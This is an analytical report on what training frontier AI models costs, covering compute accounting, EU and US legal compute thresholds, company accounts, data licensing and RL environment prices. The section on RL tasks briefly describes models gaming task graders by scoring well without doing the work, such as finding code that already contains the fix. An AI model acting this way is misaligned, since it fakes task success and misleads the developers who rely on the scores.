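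Charging V3 for its share of the fleet brings the two sides' figures much closer together. If the servers last four years and the $944 million covers the same period, the fleet costs $636 million a year. V3's 0.5% share is about $3.4 million, not far from the amortised estimate, so SemiAnalysis's number is compatible with DeepSeek's. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the other 99.5% went into developing V3, which can't be worked out from the size of the fleet or the cost of the final run. Patel and colleagues do report that a team took several months to develop V3's memory-saving form of attention.

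### What European law counts

Laws on AI mostly avoid these pricing problems by counting operations instead of dollars. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

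The total depends on what counts as training. Under an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally include all computing that contributed to the model's abilities, even if it was not part of the final run.

| Computing | Included in the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and any later training that changes the model's parameters | Yes |
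| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded examples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training the teacher model used for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during RL | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Evaluation and safety testing | No |

If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. Research counts only if its output goes into the model, so an experiment that only teaches the engineers a better method is excluded, however large it was. The EU total therefore covers more than a final run as Denain and Wu define it, because it includes private synthetic data, but much less than R&D compute.

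Distillation is treated leniently. DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to write training examples for V3. The computing used to write those examples would count towards V3's total, but the computing used to train the R1 model would not. The exemption for teacher models also seems to cover the RL that produced DeepSeek-V4's specialist models, although the same RL would have counted in full if DeepSeek had applied it directly to the final model.

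The European Commission accepts two ways of calculating total training compute. One multiplies the number of chips by the training time, peak speed and utilisation, and the other is the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. The Commission offers the second only for certain dense models. For V3, which is not dense, counting all the parameters instead of only the active ones would put the model at six times the threshold instead of a third of it. The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30%, and it counts 8-bit operations the same as 16-bit ones.

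Analysts don't necessarily follow the EU's counting rules. In its database, Epoch AI includes the base model's compute in a model's training compute but records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. A model close to the EU threshold could therefore be below it in Epoch's main column and above it in the developer's notification to the European Commission.

### A reasoning stage one-twentieth the size of pretraining

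If a developer adds a reasoning stage that takes one-twentieth as much computing as pretraining, about the ratio of R1's reported cost to V3's, the legal effect depends on who does the training.

If the original developer does the extra training, the European Commission treats the result as the same model and the total rises by 5%. V3 would go from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still far below the threshold of 10²⁵. An extra 5% can push a model over the threshold only if its pretraining took more than about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may be such a model. The basic formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ for its pretraining, and a 5% stage would bring that to 10.2 × 10²⁴. But the uncertainty in that estimate is much larger than 5%, so nobody outside DeepSeek can tell whether V4-Pro exceeds the threshold.

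A different company that downloads the model and adds the reasoning stage itself normally becomes the legal provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Its duties then cover only the changes it made. A stage that used one-twentieth of that compute would have to be almost seven times as large to reach the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the rule as applying only in exceptional cases, and the guidelines call it forward-looking because few modifications were large enough in 2025.

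If the second company can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute, the European Commission uses a fixed limit instead of a third of that figure. The limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk. Otherwise it is a third of 10²³, the level at which a model normally counts as general-purpose. A reasoning stage one-twentieth the size of V3's pretraining takes about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is well under a third of V3's total but about five times the lower fixed limit of 3.3 × 10²², so the same work could make a company a provider if the original compute is unknown.

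The annex doesn't mention rollouts, which makes RL harder to count. For models that may pose systemic risk, generating rollouts almost certainly counts, since they contribute to the model's abilities and are much like private synthetic data. For all other models, the European Commission counts only computing that contributes directly to changes in the parameters. A company could argue that this includes training on rollouts but not generating them. At the usual two operations per parameter for generation and six for training, excluding generation would remove a quarter of the RL computing.

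The guidelines describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. They are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

### California, New York and dollar thresholds

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modifications, according to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the rule the same way. Neither document mentions synthetic data, which the EU explicitly includes in its total.

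Epoch AI's estimates put Grok 4 above both thresholds, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and GPT-4 above only the European one, at 2.1 × 10²⁵. When a developer improves its own model, a reasoning stage that adds 5% to the compute matters only if the model was already within 5% of the threshold, much as in the EU. The Californian wording appears stricter for a company modifying someone else's model, because it adds the compute of the original run to that of the modification, and the summaries describe nothing like the EU's one-third minimum for the size of the modification. Even a small reasoning stage added to a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore produce another covered model.

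The dollar threshold in SB 53 applies to a developer's revenue, not to the cost of training. Legislators raised the cut-off for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost over $100 million at average cloud prices, according to a California Assembly analysis. The bill set a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuned versions of those models. Using cloud prices is in effect the rental method, which gives the same cost whether a developer owns or rents its chips.

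The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also applied to models that met two thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and a computing cost of more than $100 million. It extended to models distilled from these if their own computing cost exceeded $5 million. The EU, by contrast, leaves out the original model's training when it adds up the computing used for a distilled model.

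One drawback of a dollar threshold is that the amount of computation it allows grows as chips improve. At the speed of V3's training, 10²⁶ operations take about 82 million GPU-hours, which cost $163 million at $2 an hour. If rental prices per operation fell as fast as chip performance per dollar is rising, the same training would cost less than $100 million in a little over a year. A model could then exceed 10²⁶ operations and still fall outside a law that also required a cost above $100 million. A threshold in operations has the opposite problem, because it gradually covers smaller companies as computation gets cheaper.

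## What company accounts show about research compute

Company accounts cover a quarter or a year of spending, regardless of which models the money went into, while legal thresholds apply to a single model. The accounts are the best evidence on R&D compute, which companies rarely publish in any other form.

### Three companies' final runs

Epoch AI estimates that about $500 million of OpenAI's $5 billion R&D compute spending in 2024 went to the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. This estimate covers one company in one year and may not be typical. In January 2026, two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to publish detailed accounts. Both release most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final runs and compare it with the reported R&D compute spending. The last two columns below are calculated from the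 first two.

| Company | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5,000 million | 9.6% | $480 million | $4,520 million |
| MiniMax (Q4 2024 to Q3 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai (Q3 2024 to Q2 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

For the two Chinese companies, only the R&D compute column comes from the accounts. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs in four steps.

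1. They matched each spending period to the models released one quarter later, because a company pays for a model's computing some months before the release. MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 therefore goes with its releases from January to December 2025.
2. They added up the training FLOP of those models, mostly from Epoch AI's database. If a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's pretraining once.
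3. They converted FLOP to dollars with the cost formula described earlier.
4. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times, each time drawing utilisation, price and any unpublished FLOP totals at random from plausible ranges. This is a Monte Carlo simulation, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is.

At the middle values of Denain and Wu's ranges, about 23% utilisation and $2.12 per GPU-hour, a pretraining run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2.6 million. In 90% of draws, the cost is between $1.3 million and $5.2 million. Adding up many models does not narrow that range much, because each draw applies the same utilisation and price to all of them. Denain and Wu apply them this way because they see both as market conditions that affect every run in a period.

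Z.ai's 12.3% could therefore easily be 6% or 25%. A wrong chip price would affect the comparison between the two Chinese companies less, because it would push both shares in the same direction.

### Weak points in the estimates

The largest uncertainty is Hailuo 02, MiniMax's video model. MiniMax did not publish enough to determine its training compute, so Denain and Wu estimate the cost at $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. They describe this as about 40% of MiniMax's training compute for the year, although $18 million is more than half of the $32 million in the table. They justify such a large figure on the grounds that Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025 and that companies tend to spend more on training the products that matter most to them. This reasoning is plausible but is weak evidence about any particular model.

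Without the Hailuo models, final training runs' share of MiniMax's R&D compute falls to 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's. Denain and Wu acknowledge that this is probably too low, because they removed Hailuo's final runs from the numerator but left its experiments in the denominator. If Hailuo used a third of the R&D compute, matching its share of revenue, the share for the remaining models would be about 18%. With Hailuo included, and assuming the other models cost $17 million, the interval for Hailuo's cost alone would put the company's share anywhere between 16% and 48%.

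Z.ai's accounts have a gap in the other direction, because the $216 million covers only fees to outside computing suppliers. Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment, but its prospectus doesn't give the share used for research. Including that share would raise the R&D total and lower the 12.3%, though probably not by much, since the company appears to rely mainly on outside suppliers. MiniMax's accounts don't have this gap because it rents all its research computing.

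The compute spending figures are less certain than they look. A separate Epoch AI breakdown of the same prospectuses gives MiniMax $142 million of R&D compute for the first three quarters of 2025, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for those three quarters plus the last quarter of 2024. Unless MiniMax spent almost nothing in that extra quarter, the two analyses must include different costs. If it spent $30 million, the share for final runs would fall from 22.6% to under 19%. For Z.ai, the separate breakdown gives $183 million for the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million of Denain and Wu's total for the half-year before. Z.ai's spending may have grown that fast, but a difference in definitions could also explain the gap.

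The one-quarter delay also matters when a company is growing quickly. Anthropic's computing bill rose by about 70% in each of two successive quarters in 2026. At that rate, matching a model to the previous or next quarter's spending would change the result by a factor of about 1.7.

These are all shares of spending. Final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher, because chips doing research spend more time idle when experiments crash, engineers stop to fix errors, or there are gaps between jobs. If final runs reached 30% utilisation and research only 15%, final runs that took 10% of the money would account for 18% of the FLOP. A smaller problem is that the study gives two ranges for utilisation in RL, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Switching between them would change the estimated cost of the RL in each final run about threefold.

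The finding that final runs make up less than half of R&D compute still looks safe for Z.ai and OpenAI. To reach half, final runs would have to cost four times the estimate at Z.ai and five times the estimate at OpenAI. The finding is less certain for MiniMax, because the top of the cost range for Hailuo 02 would bring the share close to half.

### Can followers skip the experiments?

Companies run so many experiments because they can't tell in advance which ideas will work at scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes research labour and R&D compute as limiting each other. Researchers without chips can't find out which of their ideas work, and chips without researchers have nothing worth running. Tadepalli uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

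Software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

In this model, doubling R&D compute with the same researchers speeds up progress by 37%. The exponents are assumptions, but the general idea that more compute speeds up progress explains why a leading company would keep spending on experiments even when its final training runs are already expensive.

Denain and Wu list several ways for a company behind the leaders to avoid much of this cost. A follower can pick up ideas from papers and rumours, train on a leading model's answers, or study that model's behaviour to work out how its developer built it. Knowing that something is possible also helps a follower decide where to concentrate its effort. If followers can skip many experiments in these ways, they should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs than leaders do.

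MiniMax's 22.6% fits the prediction. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude in a large distillation campaign, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot, which is independent evidence that MiniMax borrowed from a leader. Z.ai's 12.3% is too close to OpenAI's 9.6% to clearly fit the prediction. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, which could be a sign of distillation. But GLM-5 could have picked this up from AI-written text on the web, and Denain and Wu give the finding little weight.

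They conclude that data from three companies, with wide error ranges, can't settle the question. More data of the same kind might not settle it either, because the share of spending on final runs depends on more than copying. A company preparing a much larger model pays for the experiments now and the final run later, so fast growth lowers the share. Releasing many models raises the share, even if the company invented every method itself.

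OpenAI spent 41 times as much as MiniMax on everything other than final runs, but only 15 times as much on the final runs. For Z.ai, the ratios are 24 and 18. Both followers therefore spent far less on exploration than OpenAI. But their models were also smaller and they were not trying to lead the field, so copying can't account for all of the savings. A better test would compare what a leader and a follower each spent to reach the same level of performance, which requires data on model performance as well as spending.

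Even a company that follows the leading AI developers can spend well beyond the cost of its final training runs. The central estimate is that MiniMax spent more than three times as much on other R&D compute as on its final runs.

### Anthropic's accounts for 2026

Anthropic's accounts show much larger sums. The company published them on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion, compared with $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amended filing in November added the third quarter, for which Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, gives $9.863 billion.

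Forlini (2026) reported the second-quarter figures separately in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, so the first-quarter figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

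The expense covers both developing models and running them for customers. Sacra warns that the last column is therefore not a gross margin, which would compare revenue only with the cost of serving customers.

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year went to research and development, with less than a third estimated to have served customers. If everything else was R&D compute, Anthropic spent at least about $6 billion on it in six months, more than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in the whole of 2024. But "most" and "less than a third" are imprecise, and some of the bill may belong to neither category.

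Epoch AI used press reports to break down Anthropic's spending in 2025, the most useful year for comparison, and presented the breakdown alongside figures from the two Chinese prospectuses.

| In millions of dollars | Anthropic (2025) | MiniMax (Q1–Q3 2025) | Z.ai (first half of 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
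| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | included above | 86 | 48 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

R&D compute was the largest expense at all three companies, at 42% of the total for Anthropic, 45% for MiniMax and 59% for Z.ai. At the two Chinese companies, it cost about two and a half to three times as much as all staff. Staff and computing costs were much closer to each other in Cottier and colleagues' estimates of development costs for four earlier models.

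Epoch AI calls the Anthropic column somewhat speculative. Its figures come from The Information, a news site that had seen the company's "optimistic" projections near the end of the year. The S-1 now provides a partial check, which supports the total. Epoch AI's two compute figures add up to $6.8 billion for 2025, and Anthropic's accounts show $4.381 billion for the first nine months. That leaves $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter, which is plausible because it falls between the $2.0 billion for the third quarter and the $3.3 billion for the first quarter of 2026.

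The check does not confirm how the $6.8 billion was divided. Epoch AI calculated the $2.7 billion for serving users from a reported gross margin of 40%, which means serving cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026, serving made up less than a third of the compute bill, or under 19 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic's models may have become far more profitable to run within months, but the two figures may also define serving differently. For example, only one might include free users.

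### Why the totals are easy to misread

Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill of $9.9 billion was 76% higher than its second-quarter bill, but the company did not necessarily use 76% more computing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, linked the quarter's loss to $5 billion of short-term compute, which Sacra says cost more than usual. If the premium on that $5 billion was 50%, the whole bill bought what $8.2 billion would have bought at normal prices. Computing would then have increased by about 46%, assuming Anthropic paid no such premium in the second quarter.

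The same caution applies to long-term growth rates. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending grew 3x per year. These rates don't measure growth in training spending alone, because they include the cost of serving a rapidly growing number of customers. They also rise when chips become scarce and fall when chips get cheaper, even if the amount of computing keeps growing at the same pace.

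Anthropic's net loss is a much worse guide to its spending on research compute. The loss was $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, nine times its total computing costs. Most of that was a $72.4 billion accounting charge for changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing instruments. The operating loss, which excludes such charges, was $693 million.

Anthropic's commitments to buy computing in future are not training costs, though they can also look like them. The contracts cover years of research and customer service for models the company has not yet designed. Forlini put the commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, including about $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026 or 2027, under contracts lasting between one and 20 years. Downing gave a total of $800 billion three days later, and Rijo put the commitments in the amended filing at $895.4 billion. The totals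 probably differ partly because they include different contracts.

### One week inside Anthropic's research compute

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports two of Anthropic's results for the week of 13–20 July: safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute, and research and development driven by AI used about 12%.

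Anthropic's average weekly compute bill in the third quarter was about $760 million. If two-thirds of that went to R&D, 6% of the R&D share would be about $30 million and 12% about $60 million. One week of safety work would then have cost roughly as much as all of MiniMax's final runs for 2025. The amounts for mid-July were probably lower, because the bill was rising quickly and mid-July is early in the quarter that the average covers.

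The 12% may include work that a company would once have paid people to do. When an AI agent writes code or runs an experiment, the expense appears under compute, not salaries. A company that uses its own models for more of its research could therefore report rising R&D compute spending without doing larger training runs.

One week is a small sample because a developer might finish a large training run one week and run many small experiments the next, which would change every percentage. The two categories may also overlap, since an AI agent can work on safety. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor these measures, which would at least show how much they vary.

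### OpenAI's 2025 statements and SpaceX

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 became public after the journalist Ed Zitron obtained the audited statement and the Financial Times verified it, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter series by capefearadvisors on the Anthropic filing. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Nearly $17 billion of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

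A second estimate of OpenAI's computing bill comes from Greg Brockman, the company's president, who testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI reports that this is triple the amount for 2025, which implies about $16.7 billion for that year. That figure is close to the Microsoft payments, which suggests the scale is right, but the match could be partly a coincidence because OpenAI also rents computing from other companies and Microsoft may have received money for other things.

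Neither number separates spending on research from spending on serving ChatGPT's users. Epoch AI's $5 billion figure for 2024 covers only R&D compute, so comparing it with $16.7 billion would exaggerate how fast OpenAI's research spending grew.

SpaceX's accounts present a different problem because it owns the chips behind xAI, the developer of Grok. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They record rent as an expense in the period when they use the chips. An owner pays for chips upfront and spreads the cost over several years, as in the amortised method. SpaceX could therefore spend heavily on chips in one year and use them for training later.

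SpaceX also rents chips to Anthropic, a rival of xAI. Forlini reported that Anthropic signed deals between May and October 2026 for up to $120.5 billion of computing on SpaceX's Nvidia GPUs through 2029. Even an exact figure for SpaceX's GPU spending would therefore be a poor guide to the cost of training Grok. Adding that spending to Anthropic's expenses would count some of the same machines twice.

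Estimates of use avoid the ownership problem because they count the computing a developer uses, whoever owns it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a method for making such estimates for five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). But these estimates also combine research with serving customers, so they can't provide a training cost either.

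### Why accounts can't price a model

A company's accounts group spending by period and purpose. Developing a model often takes several reporting periods, and one experiment can improve many later models. Even if Z.ai's final runs cost exactly $27 million, its accounts would not show how much of that went to each release. Dividing R&D compute by the number of models would assign the same cost to a small update as to a new base model.

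Company accounts put an upper limit on what a company spent on final training runs. MiniMax, for example, can't have spent more on final runs than its total R&D compute bill for the same period. For the large American companies, this limit is too high to rule out much.

Accounts are even less informative about the split between pretraining and RL. Both stages use rented GPU-hours, which suppliers can bill in the same way. Analysts often call the cost of serving customers "inference", but the technical term means running a trained model, which includes generating rollouts for RL. Accountants would normally treat the computing for rollouts as research, so a company with a high R&D share may not be spending most of its money on pretraining.

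The reported cost of MiniMax-M1's RL stage, $0.53 million, is about 0.4% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on R&D compute over four quarters. Both figures can be correct, but neither is the full cost of M1.

Calculating that cost would require a record of what each job on the cluster was for. Morrison and colleagues kept such a record for the OLMo models, and Anthropic's July snapshot suggests that a leading company can also sort its computing by purpose.

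## What data, expert labour and training environments cost

A complete record of computing jobs would still leave out what a company pays for data. Epoch AI's breakdown of the MiniMax and Z.ai accounts doesn't list data spending separately. Unless the companies counted purchased data as a staff cost, it must fall under "other" expenses, which presumably also include marketing and offices. At both companies, these other expenses were smaller than spending on R&D compute.

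Developers' main data costs are licensing text, settling lawsuits over text they have already used, paying experts to write and grade answers, and buying or building the environments used to train models with RL. They rarely publish these amounts, so most public figures come from press reports, suppliers or interviews.

### Licensed text

Developers copy most pretraining text from the public web without paying for it. The main exceptions are deals with large publishers and platforms. Lee (2026), in *AI 시대 가장 비싼 데이터는 무엇인가* ("What is the most expensive data in the AI era?"), collected the reported prices. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for its users' posts, and OpenAI pays an estimated $70 million. OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal, is worth up to $250 million over five years. These figures come from press reports because most parties to such deals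 don't disclose the amounts.

At those prices, the two deals would cost OpenAI at most $120 million a year. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* put the company's expected 2025 training spending at over $9 billion, so the two licences come to little more than 1% of that. OpenAI has other licences, including with The Atlantic and Vox Media, but those deals would have to be far more expensive to rival the cost of computing.

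### Settlements over text already used

The largest known payment for training text is the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by a group of authors over books it had downloaded from the pirate libraries LibGen and PiLiMi. AI Law Wiki puts this at roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works. The total equals 37% of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's R&D compute spending in 2025.

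Anthropic was paying the $3,000 for the way it had obtained each book, not for training on it. A developer that bought its copies would have avoided most of the cost. According to Silicon Canals, the settlement leaves in place an earlier ruling that Anthropic's use of books to train Claude was fair use, an exception in American copyright law. That ruling does not bind other courts.

A federal judge approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. Outlook Business reported that the lawyers' share is just over $101 million, which leaves a little under $1.4 billion for authors and publishers. Anthropic is paying in four instalments between October 2025 and September 2027.

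Developers could end up paying much more for text they have already used. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) described the case as the first of dozens of AI copyright suits to settle. Some authors and publishers opted out and are suing Anthropic separately, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reported several appeals against the settlement.

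### What the unpaid text would cost

Licences and settlements reach only a small share of the people who wrote the training text. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay for all of it. They used replacement cost, which is what a developer would have to pay workers to write the same amount of text from scratch:

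Dataset cost = words ÷ (30 × 60) × $3.85

Kandpal and Raffel assume that people write 30 words per minute, a typing speed that leaves almost no time for thought or research, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At those rates, writing costs about $2.14 per thousand words, or $150 for a novel. They chose low values on purpose. The Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost about $86,000 by their method, but its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing.

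"The Most Expensive Part of an LLM Should Be Its Training Data" covers 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. It estimates that paying people to write the training text from scratch would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. It puts the ratio at 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, though the DeepSeek-V3 figure is far above the paper's own headline range.

DeepSeek-V3's ratio of writing wages to computing cost is so high mainly because its computing was cheap. If every token counts as a word, paying people to write its 14.8 trillion tokens would cost about $32 billion, or 5,700 times the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for computing. The 15.6 trillion tokens behind Llama 3.1 405B would cost $33 billion, which is only about 540 times its $62 million of computing. The hypothetical wages are almost the same for both models, and more efficient training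 raises the ratio even if the amount of text stays the same.

Nobody has paid this wage bill, so it can't be part of what a model cost. Kandpal and Raffel themselves call the expense "seldom paid", and they are arguing about what developers ought to pay. It falls outside all four training cost boundaries, including full development cost, unless a court or a new law makes developers owe it.

A developer that had to pay for its training text would also probably not pay this much. The method ignores quality, so it includes wages for writing text that nobody would commission. The developer would instead buy less text and train on it more times. Kandpal and Raffel cite an experiment in which training on the same data four times did little harm. Repeating data this way could by itself cut the bill by up to three-quarters.

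They also give arguments against paying at all. A programmer who learns something from a blog post and then earns a promotion owes the blogger nothing, and one could argue that a model learns in a similar way. Compulsory payment might also mean that only the richest companies could afford to develop models. For three of the ten developers they examined, the wage bill was larger than a year's revenue.

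### Expert answers and grading

In post-training, developers pay many of the people whose work they use. Suppliers such as Mercor and Surge AI recruit professionals to write example answers, set difficult questions and grade a model's output. Recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour and some scientists $170, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

At Labelbox, which supplies specialists to OpenAI, about 20% of contractors earn over $90 an hour, according to ForkLog. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reported that platforms run by Alibaba and ByteDance pay professionals 100 to 500 yuan (about $14 to $70) for a task that can take hours.

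Advertised rates can also be higher than actual earnings. In Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, a contributor describes mathematics work advertised at $50 an hour. Half the tasks were reviews of other people's questions, which paid $25 an hour, and contributors were paid nothing for questions that the model answered too quickly. Someone who split their time equally between writing and reviewing questions would average at most $37.50 an hour.

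Suppliers' revenues are a better guide to what developers spend, because they include the supplier's own share. The Information, which saw Mercor's financial documents, reported gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of AI models. This total was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for that year. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Mercor's revenue figures reportedly include what it pays its experts, so they are close to what customers paid.

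All of Mercor's model-making customers together therefore paid it about $560 million in six months, or 6% of Anthropic's compute bill for the same period. But Mercor is only one supplier. Another, Surge AI, had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024, according to a Forbes report cited in Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) ("The hidden world of large-model data").

Nobody has a reliable total for industry spending. Investors and insiders roughly estimated that it exceeded $10 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from about five companies, according to *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge. Those companies would then average around $2 billion each, twice the $1 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on experts and RL environments in 2025, according to ForkLog. Chinese developers spend much less. Forbes estimated that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data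 firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

A data supplier's valuation can be mistaken for the cost of data. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, but that was the price of a stake in the company.

### RL environments and tasks

An RL task consists of an instruction and a grader, usually a program that scores the model's attempt. The environment is everything the model can act on during an attempt. For example, the environment might be a copy of Excel, the instruction might be to build a table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the result with a correct table.

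In 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment suppliers and AI developers for Epoch AI about the market for training environments. The prices they collected are what insiders remembered or had heard. The lower website figure comes from SemiAnalysis.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
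| Contract with a supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

Chinese prices are similar. Huxiu reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $140 to $420) for a record of real user behaviour and about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,400) for a complete work process involving several tools.

Training tasks usually cost more than the simulated software they run in. One simulated application can support hundreds of tasks, and 300 tasks at $1,000 each would cost 15 times as much as a $20,000 simulated website. SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of these websites to develop ChatGPT Agent, but at $20,000 each, even 900 would have cost only $18 million.

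Tasks are expensive largely because people have to check them. A model may find a way to score well without doing the work. In a programming task, for instance, it might look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Suppliers test tasks repeatedly to close such loopholes. They may also have a second person solve a task without seeing the answer, to show that it can be done.

Tasks also have to be the right difficulty for the model. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, RL has no better answers to reinforce. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was easier than managing them and controlling quality.

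Purchases from suppliers are only part of the cost, because developers also build environments themselves. They record this work as salaries, so its cost overlaps with the staff share of development cost.

### Does reasoning training move spending from chips to people?

The price of a task can be close to the cost of the computing used to train on it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu work at Mechanize, which sells RL tasks. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025), they assume that a model makes 64 attempts at each task and writes 500,000 tokens per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, one task costs $480 in computing per training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses it in five runs. They conclude that paying only $100 for such a task would be a false economy, because a poor task wastes the computing.

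Their $2,400 estimate is probably too high for many runs. The $15 is the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4, which may include a profit. The 500,000 tokens was a forecast, and they estimated that the average at the time was about 100,000. They attribute the 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek describes 16 per question for R1-Zero. With 16 attempts and their other assumptions unchanged, five uses would cost $600.

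If a task uses $2,400 of computing, a task price of $200 to $2,000 would make up 8% to 45% of the combined cost. If it uses $600, the price would make up 25% to 77%. Paying people could therefore account for a small part of an RL stage's cost or most of it, depending on the task and the length of the attempts.

For a whole company, compute still costs far more than RL environments. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with the $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on R&D compute in 2026. A closer comparison is with Anthropic's own compute bill, which was about $21 billion from October 2025 to September 2026, according to its accounts. If two-thirds of that was for R&D, $1 billion would be about 7% of its R&D compute spending. The $1 billion was a plan,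 and Anthropic may have spent more or less.

OpenAI's reported figures are similar. It planned to spend $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025, about 11% of its expected spending on training. ForkLog reported that this budget would reach $8 billion by 2030, growing about 50% a year. The Decoder put training costs for 2026 at up to $19 billion, about double the 2025 figure. If both forecasts were right, spending on experts and environments would have fallen as a share of training costs in 2026.

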